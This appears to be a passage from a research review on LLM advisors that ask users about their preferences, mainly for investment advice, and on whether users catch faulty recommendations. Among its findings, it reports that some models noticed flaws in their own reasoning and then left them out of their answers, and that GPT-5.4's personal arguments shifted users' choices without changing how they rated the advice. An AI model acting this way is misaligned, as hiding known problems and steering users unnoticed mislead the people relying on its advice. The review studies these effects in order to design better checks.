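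With the personal arguments, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without them, and participants moved further towards the ranking GPT-5.4 was defending. They also felt more influenced (5.20 against 4.46), but their ratings of the advice's quality and correctness, and of their trust in the AI, hardly differed. In tests of seven such ratings, the effects on six were smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, a limit Rahman and colleagues chose after collecting the data. The result for the seventh, likeability, was inconclusive.

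This experiment shows that ratings can stay the same when advice changes what people decide. Participants who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking, even though they considered its advice less correct. Part of this is because they had more room to move. The experiment doesn't show that people accept unsuitable investments, because the three stocks the researchers chose were all reasonable options.

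### How closely people check an answer after answering questions

Being asked about their preferences may affect how carefully people read the advice that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each person completed three of them. Half the participants got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

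Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week and left open whether the participant would fit the lock themselves or have someone else do it. The questions covered two of the three parts. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance with LLMs so they could control what each one contained. Of the three answers a participant saw, one was correct and the other two each broke one requirement. For instance, a participant who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a self-installation plan in which the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive.

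The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, and participants had instructions to check the answer against them. Even so, those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for those who hadn't. They also accepted more of the faulty answers without asking for changes (first row of the table). The last two columns split this group's faulty answers by whether the questions had covered the part with the fault.

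| Faulty answers | No questions | Two questions | Fault in a covered part | Fault elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Participant named the fault in a request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Participant later said they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

Participants who had answered questions accepted more faulty answers than those who hadn't, and almost all of the difference came from faults in the parts the questions had covered. When the fault was elsewhere, they accepted 43% of answers and named the fault in 37%, close to the figures for people who had answered no questions. Zheng and colleagues placed each fault equally often in covered and uncovered parts, so the covered faults weren't inherently harder to find.

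The overall effect on error detection is less certain, because the groups with and without questions did not differ significantly, in statistical terms, in how often they noticed faults or named them. Participants who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% against 61%. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty answers was about the same in both groups, at 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

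Some of that readiness was justified. The group that was asked questions got answers that followed their stated preferences, while the group without questions got options chosen at random. The group without questions asked for changes for reasons of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% in the group with questions. A person who rejected a faulty travel plan because they wanted a livelier hotel might not have noticed that the plan was over budget. The rise from 39% to 52% therefore probably overstates how much the questions reduced people's ability to catch errors.

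Even when the AI asked no questions, users accepted more than a third of the faulty answers unchanged, although 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when using AI. In the 84 cases where participants later said they had suspected a problem but hadn't identified it, they left the faulty paragraph unchanged 90% of the time. They also left it unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the specific fault. Participants reported this after the researchers had explained the faults, so some may have overestimated what they had noticed.

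### Whether people would notice a wrong profile

Zheng and colleagues studied how closely people check an answer after elicitation. They did not test whether people can detect a wrong profile, because every answer followed the preferences that the participant had just expressed, and the faults concerned separate requirements. For example, a participant who chose to fit the lock themselves never received a plan to hire an installer, a contradiction they might have spotted at once.

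The result does apply to advice that follows one answer but neglects another fact. If an advisor asks the 61-year-old man about risk and then recommends putting 90% of his portfolio in stocks, the advice matches his answer. He may consider the subject settled and not check whether the portfolio can also provide the money he needs over the next four years.

A wrong profile can also be harder to detect than a late delivery. Participants in this experiment had a written list to compare with the answer, but clients have to compare advice with preferences they may not have put into words. They may also lack the facts they need to judge the advice. For example, someone who says "growth" when they mean "value" won't see a contradiction when the advisor recommends growth stocks. In a pilot with 21 people, six caught a broken requirement, but only one caught a factual error that they could have found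 by opening the source.

People can even fail to notice when their own choice is misreported to them. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people repeatedly chose the better of two AI responses and explained why. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some gave reasons for the choice they hadn't made.

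People had little personal stake in these texts, and the page no longer showed the two responses side by side. Wu notes that in earlier research on moral and political attitudes, people noticed 33% to 50% of such swaps. Investors' attitudes to losses are probably closer to those attitudes than to a preference between two chatbot answers, but even at that rate investors would miss at least half of the errors.

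Someone who does notice a discrepancy may decide that the AI is right. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared their ratings of their own traits with an AI's ratings based on their communications. In 24% of 411 evaluations, they looked for a middle ground. One person concluded that the AI had been right about how talkative they were. Deferring to the AI is useful if it has found something the person overlooked, but it could also lead a client to accept a mistake about their risk tolerance.

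### Why answering questions can make people feel understood

In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions rated the assistant 5.4 out of 7 for understanding which requirements and preferences mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 against 5.7). But their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher, so the effect seems to concern this task more than their opinion of the assistant.

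Zheng and colleagues suggest that this happens because of grounding, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to continue. If a waiter asks how you would like your steak and repeats "medium rare", you stop thinking about it, even though you know only that the waiter heard you, not that the kitchen will cook it correctly. Similarly, a client who has just discussed risk with an advisor may feel that the subject is settled and pay less attention to it in the advice.

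Personalisation could have the same effect. A paragraph that follows a preference the reader has just stated looks like a careful response to their needs, so they may skim the rest. People who have already thought about a topic may also read about it faster, although this alone wouldn't explain why they accept more errors. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the answers it received.

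One way to separate them would be to have an assistant ask questions and then ignore the answers. The unpersonalised advisor in the experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues came close to this, since it never received the participants' answers. Participants still rated it 5.76 for understanding their needs. This fits the idea that answering questions is enough to make people feel understood. But the experiment had no group that skipped the questions, so it can't show that the questions caused the rating.

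### Satisfaction as a measure of success

Developers often judge a questioning method by user satisfaction. In a randomised study, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people rated a health assistant that asked for context as more helpful, relevant and tailored than one that didn't. The questions may well have improved the answers, but satisfaction can also rise because people like the exchange, and ratings don't separate the two effects. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on search, cites a study of voice queries in which clarification improved people's experience even when it didn't improve the system's performance.

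Zheng and colleagues found a similar problem. Satisfaction was higher in the group with questions (5.3 against 4.9), although two-thirds of the answers in both groups were faulty. The questions partly improved the service, but people also accepted more faulty answers, which the satisfaction ratings alone would not show.

Participants rated faulty answers 0.35 points less useful than correct ones on a seven-point scale, so the ratings were somewhat sensitive to errors. But faulty answers scored 0.28 points higher when the fault was in a part covered by the questions than when it was elsewhere. People were also less likely to name faults in those parts.

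In other tasks, ratings can be unrelated to success. For *GAUGE* (2026), a panel of people rated 150 transcripts of conversations with task-performing agents. Their satisfaction ratings had no significant correlation with whether the agent had completed the task, and 57.5% of the conversations they rated highly had failed. Ratings of clarity and helpfulness predicted success no better. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), changes in 162 users' impressions of an LLM were also unrelated to performance, but they were related to whether the LLM had met users' expectations and how much more capable users felt.

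User satisfaction is a reasonable measure of whether people enjoy a conversation or would use an advisor again. It measures the quality of advice better when users can soon judge the result. A traveller knows by the end of dinner whether the restaurant suited them, but an investor may not discover that a portfolio was too risky until the next market crash.

To test whether users can catch errors, researchers need to plant some and compare how often people accept correct and faulty advice, as Zheng and colleagues did. An experiment on investment advice could do this by randomly assigning wrong profiles and recording how many participants object. Takayanagi and colleagues collected ratings after elicitation had failed by accident, but didn't report whether any of those participants told the advisor that its recommendations didn't fit.

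## Catching and correcting a wrong profile before advising

Users often accept advice based on their own answers without checking it closely, so the advisor has to look for mistakes in the profile. Before giving advice, it can compare the answers with each other, with earlier answers, and with known facts. It can then read the profile back to the user and ask about anything that conflicts. No published study appears to have tested this whole sequence, but several have tested parts of it.

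### Contradictions within the answers

The investor who wanted both consumer discretionary companies and non-cyclical stocks contradicted themselves within one conversation, so the advisor needed no outside information to find the problem. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured how often LLMs notice such problems. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its 4,623 requests for films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, each with one deliberate flaw. Eleven models, including those two and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered the requests without being told to look for flaws.

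On average, the models flagged 63% of the requests that contradicted themselves, the user's history or the facts about the items, but only 10% of those that left out something necessary. For example, a person choosing between two weight benches wanted one that could support their weight and plates but didn't say how heavy those were. The models objected to only 0.55% of 400 sound requests, so a contradiction that a model flags is probably real. The main danger is the contradictions it doesn't flag.

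Some models detected a flaw but didn't mention it in their answers. Chen and colleagues could read the reasoning that seven models produced before answering. When this reasoning identified a contradiction, the answer omitted it 23% of the time. When it identified missing information, the answer omitted that 73% of the time. A developer could reduce such omissions by making the check a separate step, in which the model must list every conflict before recommending anything.

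The profile check should use the client's own statements, because a summary may already have dropped one of two conflicting statements. Leaving out irrelevant material also helps. When researchers removed it from 400 cases, the models' combined score for spotting, explaining and handling flaws rose from 0.53 to 0.67 out of 1.

A client's choices can also contradict their words. If GUIDE gives a high rank to a portfolio that breaks a rule the client stated, such as "nothing above 40% risk", it can ask whether the rule is absolute and exactly where the limit is. If the client's choices keep breaking a hard rule, GUIDE downgrades the rule. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test these checks separately. Downgrading a rule seems reasonable for tastes but dangerous for limits that protect the client. For example, the 61-year-old trader would still need $20,000 a year until his pension starts, even if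 he picked the riskier portfolio in every comparison.

### Earlier answers and known facts

Comparing a profile with known facts can expose errors about circumstances. A client who gives a ten-year investment horizon but plans to start living on the money next month has made a mistake or misunderstood the question. Facts can't refute a statement about risk tolerance, because a person of any age or income may be bold or cautious. An unusual answer is a reason to ask a follow-up question, but it isn't evidence of an error by itself.

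Earlier answers help an advisor with returning clients, but they can also make the advisor too confident. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave LLM agents 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone, along with a record of 3,051 things the phone's fictional owner had done. Some details missing from the tasks were in the record, such as the owner's usual restaurant, but only the owner could supply others, such as the size of tonight's party. As Qwen 3.8 27B received more of the record, it asked fewer needless questions, but the share of details it asked for among those only the owner could supply also fell, from 33.6% to 21.2%.

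### Reading the profile back

Reading a profile back gives the client a chance to correct it, but people don't want an assistant to confirm everything. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, showed people 500 conversations in five languages and collected about 1,500 choices between possible replies. The user's earlier preference was clear and still valid in some conversations, had become doubtful in others, and had been changed by the user in others. The table shows which kind of reply people preferred.

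| Reply | Preference still valid | Doubtful | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the earlier preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Confirm that it still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When an earlier preference was doubtful, people wanted the assistant to address the doubt but were evenly split over how. Models mostly didn't address it. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 59% of replies relied mainly on the earlier preference when it was doubtful, and 52% did so even when the user had changed it.

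When the models chose from four replies, two of them suitable, they picked a suitable one more than 80% of the time in both situations. They also followed 95% of instructions to use a particular kind of reply, but general advice in the prompt about when to use each kind didn't reliably help. A developer would therefore do better to have the program determine when to confirm and then instruct the model to do it.

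These conversations concerned everyday preferences, where acting on an old one does little harm. Before an LLM gives investment advice, summarizing the whole profile seems worth one extra turn, even if most entries are settled. The summary's wording probably matters, because a client can easily agree that they have "moderate risk tolerance" without knowing what the label implies. The woman with $30,000 could more easily check a statement such as "You would hate to see your savings fall to $24,000, but you would probably not sell."

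If the advisor reads the profile back and the client confirms it, that is weak evidence that the profile is right, because people often fail to notice when someone misdescribes choices they made. Reading the profile back also can't resolve a contradiction if the client agrees with both conflicting statements, so the advisor has to point out the conflict and ask about it.

### One clarifying question

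Bakshi and colleagues tested such a question in October 2026 with the profiles of 200 real American households and seven current models. Every prompt showed the household's 2007 answer to the four-level risk question as the client's previous answer. The client's answer today came in three versions:

- **Stable:** the client repeats the previous answer and confirms it when asked.
- **Mistaken:** the client picks a neighbouring level, but says when asked that they misunderstood and the previous answer still holds.
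- **Changed:** the client picks the same neighbouring level and says when asked that the change is deliberate.

Good advice should be the same for the stable and mistaken clients but different for the client who has changed. The unwanted swing is the average difference between the advice to the stable and mistaken clients. The response to a real change is how far the advice moves in the right direction between the stable and changed clients. The table gives both in percentage points of stock share, averaged over the seven models.

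| Method | Unwanted swing | Response to a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Advise at once, with a note that the answer is unreliable | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Ask one question, then advise | 1.9 | 36.8 |
| Put the same question and reply in a single prompt | 2.0 | 36.2 |

Without the question, the models mostly followed today's answer, even though they also had the previous one. Giving a model the client's history was therefore not enough to make its advice consistent.

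The note cut both figures by about half. No warning could have lowered only one of them, because the mistaken client and the changed client look identical until they explain the new answer, so a model that discounts the answer must do so for both. The question worked because the reply contained new information. It worked almost as well when the researchers put the exchange into one prompt, so the conversation itself made little difference.

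All seven models had an unwanted swing of less than 3 points after the question. Their response to a real change rose by 12% on average. It rose by 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had reacted least to the new answer at first, apparently because it had partly discounted a change that nobody had explained. Asking also led Claude Sonnet 5.5 to recommend 2.8 points less in stocks to stable clients, which failed one of the tests the researchers had set in advance.

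These results are a best case because the researchers wrote the question and scripted clear replies. The mistaken client says outright that they misunderstood and names the correct statement. The test shows that models act on a clear correction, but not that real clients can give one. The question also offered "uncertainty" as a possible reason for the change, but no scripted client gave that reason, which may be the most common one among real clients.

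The script also treated the mistaken client's earlier answer as correct. A real client's earlier answer is just as likely to be wrong as the later one. A client who sees the earlier answer on the screen might also return to it just to appear consistent.

Replies can also create new conflicts. In *PersonaCUABench*, the web-browsing test described earlier, 9% of the simulated users' replies to questions contradicted their assigned task. Li and colleagues report that cases with such a reply scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for other cases where the agent asked a question. An advisor should therefore check a correction against the rest of the profile, as it would any other answer.

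### Warnings and extra questions

Bakshi and colleagues also tried the note in their main audit, where the profiles contained each household's actual answers from 2007 and 2009. In the note, they told the model that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six models and by 1.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With the note, Claude Sonnet 5.5's swing was 5.2 points, close to its benchmark of 4.6.

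By that measure the note looks like a success, but it also changed the advice. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk got an average recommendation of 22% in stocks instead of 4%, or about $8,100 instead of $1,500 for a client with $37,000. Clients at the two boldest levels got 6 to 8 percentage points less in stocks. The benchmark moves each client towards the attitude that their own circumstances predict, but the models moved everyone towards a similar middle portfolio and gave more weight to age.

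Another remedy, tested for 171 people in the Basel and Berlin study, was to add their answers to three questions about money: how likely they would be to put 10% of their income in a growth fund, 5% in a conservative stock, and 10% in government bonds. The swing fell by 1.5 to 5.4 points for six models. But the advice also varied less between people, so the ratio of the swing to that variation showed no detectable change for six of the seven models. The extra answers also lowered the average recommendation by 5.8 to 12.1 points.

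This doesn't show that longer questionnaires fail, because the three questions concern different products. Questions help most when they are parallel, which means that each measures the same attitude equally well and their errors are unrelated. For k parallel questions with a reliability of r each, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average answer:

Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

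If one answer has a reliability of 0.47, as in the American survey, the average of answers to three questions has a reliability of 1.41/1.94, or 0.73. Attitude accounts for 47% of the variation in a single answer and error for the other 53%. Averaging three answers leaves the variation from attitude unchanged but cuts the variation from error to about a third, so attitude accounts for about 73% of what remains. Two questions would give a reliability of 0.64 and five would give 0.82, so each additional question helps less.

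A more reliable score should also get more weight. With three parallel questions, the weight on the part of the score that the client's circumstances don't predict would rise from about 0.33 to about 0.6.

Bakshi and colleagues recommend this remedy but didn't test it. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because errors made in one sitting are often related. They also suggest averaging a returning client's answers over the years. Errors made years apart are less likely to be related, but an average of old and new answers is slow to reflect a real change in the client's attitude.

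### When another question is worth its cost

An advisor that asked about every doubtful entry would soon exhaust the client's patience. Expected information gain can't settle when to stop, because it ignores how much the answer would improve the advice. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose a method called REVOIR that compares two quantities:

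Value of advising now = expected value of the best advice, given what the advisor believes

Value of asking = expected value of the best advice after the reply − cost of the question and reply

REVOIR asks a question only if asking has a higher expected value than advising immediately. Suppose a client's latest risk answer conflicts with an earlier one, and the advisor thinks the latest is 70% likely to be right. Each answer calls for a different portfolio, which is worth 10 to the client if it fits and 4 if it doesn't. Following the latest answer has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If a question would reveal the right answer 90% of the time, following the reply has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. The question is worth asking if its burden on the client is less than the difference, 1.2.

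If the two portfolios are so similar that the wrong one is still worth 9.5, advising now is worth 9.85 and asking first is worth 9.95. Asking then gains only 0.1, although it removes as much uncertainty as before.

REVOIR estimates these values because it can't calculate them exactly in a real conversation. It has an LLM propose several things the user might want, simulates the user's replies to possible questions, and scores the advice that would follow. In a simulated kitchen, it prepared meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included examples of other users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked.

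In another test, on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4 mini, methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as this method but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

REVOIR is more likely to answer at once if the user can correct a bad answer afterwards. That would be risky for investments, where clients may notice a mistake too late. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. It also looks just one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

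Sometimes an advisor can tell without any estimates that a question is unnecessary. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group choosing an apartment when one person's preference between two features is unknown. If the same apartment is best either way, the advisor should recommend it without asking. If the best apartment depends on the preference, the advisor should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute limits, no question about preferences can help, and the advisor should propose the smallest change to the limits that would let one qualify.

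The benchmark contains 4,320 tasks in pairs that look alike, except that one can go ahead immediately and the other needs a question or a changed limit. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in tasks that could go ahead, where it intervened needlessly or otherwise failed 14% of the time, compared with under 1% in the other tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same problem, with 468 of its 551 errors in tasks that could go ahead. The prompt affected results a lot. On a separate set of 540 pairs, spelling out what the reply had to contain raised the share of pairs that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right from 77% to 98%.

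On the simulated iPhone, by contrast, agents asked too little. Ning and colleagues scored the questions by recall, the share of the owner-only details that the agent asked for, and precision, the share of its requests that brought out a new one. The table shows the effect of adding a step in which the agent had to look for gaps and ask about them before starting the task.

| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Recall | Precision | Times it asked, per task |
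|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39% → 54% | 26% → 85% | 60% → 43% | 0.24 → 1.37 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26% → 35% | 21% → 69% | 71% → 61% | 0.21 → 0.84 |

The two benchmarks' results probably differ because they present the choice differently. The apartment tasks listed asking as an option, whereas the phone agents had to realise by themselves that something was missing. A chat-based advisor must also realise this by itself unless its developer adds a step like this one. The step made the phone agents more successful, even though more than half of Claude Sonnet 5's requests were then unnecessary. It is usually worthwhile for investment advice, where a missed question can do far more harm than a needless one.

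### Correcting a client or overriding them

Bakshi and colleagues point out that moving a client from 4% to 22% in stocks by discounting their stated preference corrects an error if the client's answer was a mistake, but overrides the client if the caution was real. Better statistics can't solve this problem, because neither a single answer nor the benchmark's formula can distinguish a mistake from real caution.

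They prefer remedies that get more information from the client, such as more questions, a follow-up or a record of past answers. The advice becomes steadier because the advisor knows the client better. If a firm does give less weight to a client's answers, they recommend doing so in the program's calculations rather than through a note in the prompt, so that the firm can check the adjustment and explain it to the client.

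Some clients will still be unsure after a follow-up question, so the advisor needs a default. As the 61-year-old and the young saver illustrate, a limited capacity for loss can justify recommending less risk than a client accepts, but nothing comparable justifies recommending more.

The advisor should also question unexpected answers, whether they are cautious or risky. If it asked clients to confirm only the cautious ones, it would gradually push them towards stocks, even though they gave every final answer themselves.

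### What regulators expect and how to audit an advisor

European suitability rules already require advisors to collect reliable information and check its consistency, according to Bakshi and colleagues, who cite *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The guidelines define robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management provided through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use, a definition that seems to include an investment firm's LLM advisor. In the United States, a 2016 FINRA report and 2017 SEC staff guidance on automated advice stress the design of the questionnaire.

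These documents were written when automated advisors typically turned questionnaire scores into portfolios by a visible rule. A firm could comply with them by checking each client's answers for contradictions and still not know how much its LLM's advice depends on one answer. Bakshi and colleagues therefore propose that a suitability assessment also report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again, though they don't claim that current rules require this.

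Their same-person audit measures it in four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that the same people gave to the same risk question at different times, from a public survey or from the firm's returning clients.
2. Ask the advisor for a recommendation with each answer, keeping everything else in the profile the same.
3. Send some profiles twice without any change, to see how much the advice varies by chance.
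4. Calculate the swing, then divide it by the standard deviation of the recommendations across clients.

Developers usually test an advisor on invented clients and check that bold clients get more stocks than cautious ones. An advisor that overreacts to a client's answer about risk does well on this test. An advisor could also reduce its swing by giving everyone nearly the same portfolio, and the division in the last step guards against this opposite fault.

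The audit would still miss an advisor that ignored the risk answer and went only by age, because that advisor would have no swing. A firm should therefore also measure how the advisor responds to a change that the client confirms, as in the clarification test. Both tests are inexpensive. In the study, the main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98, and the clarification test cost another $64.

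They have published their code and all the models' replies, but they warn that a firm could tune its advisor to do well on these households without improving its advice to anyone else. They recommend that a firm test its advisor on its own returning clients instead. That test could also use whole conversations, which would show whether the advisor asks about a changed answer without being scripted to.
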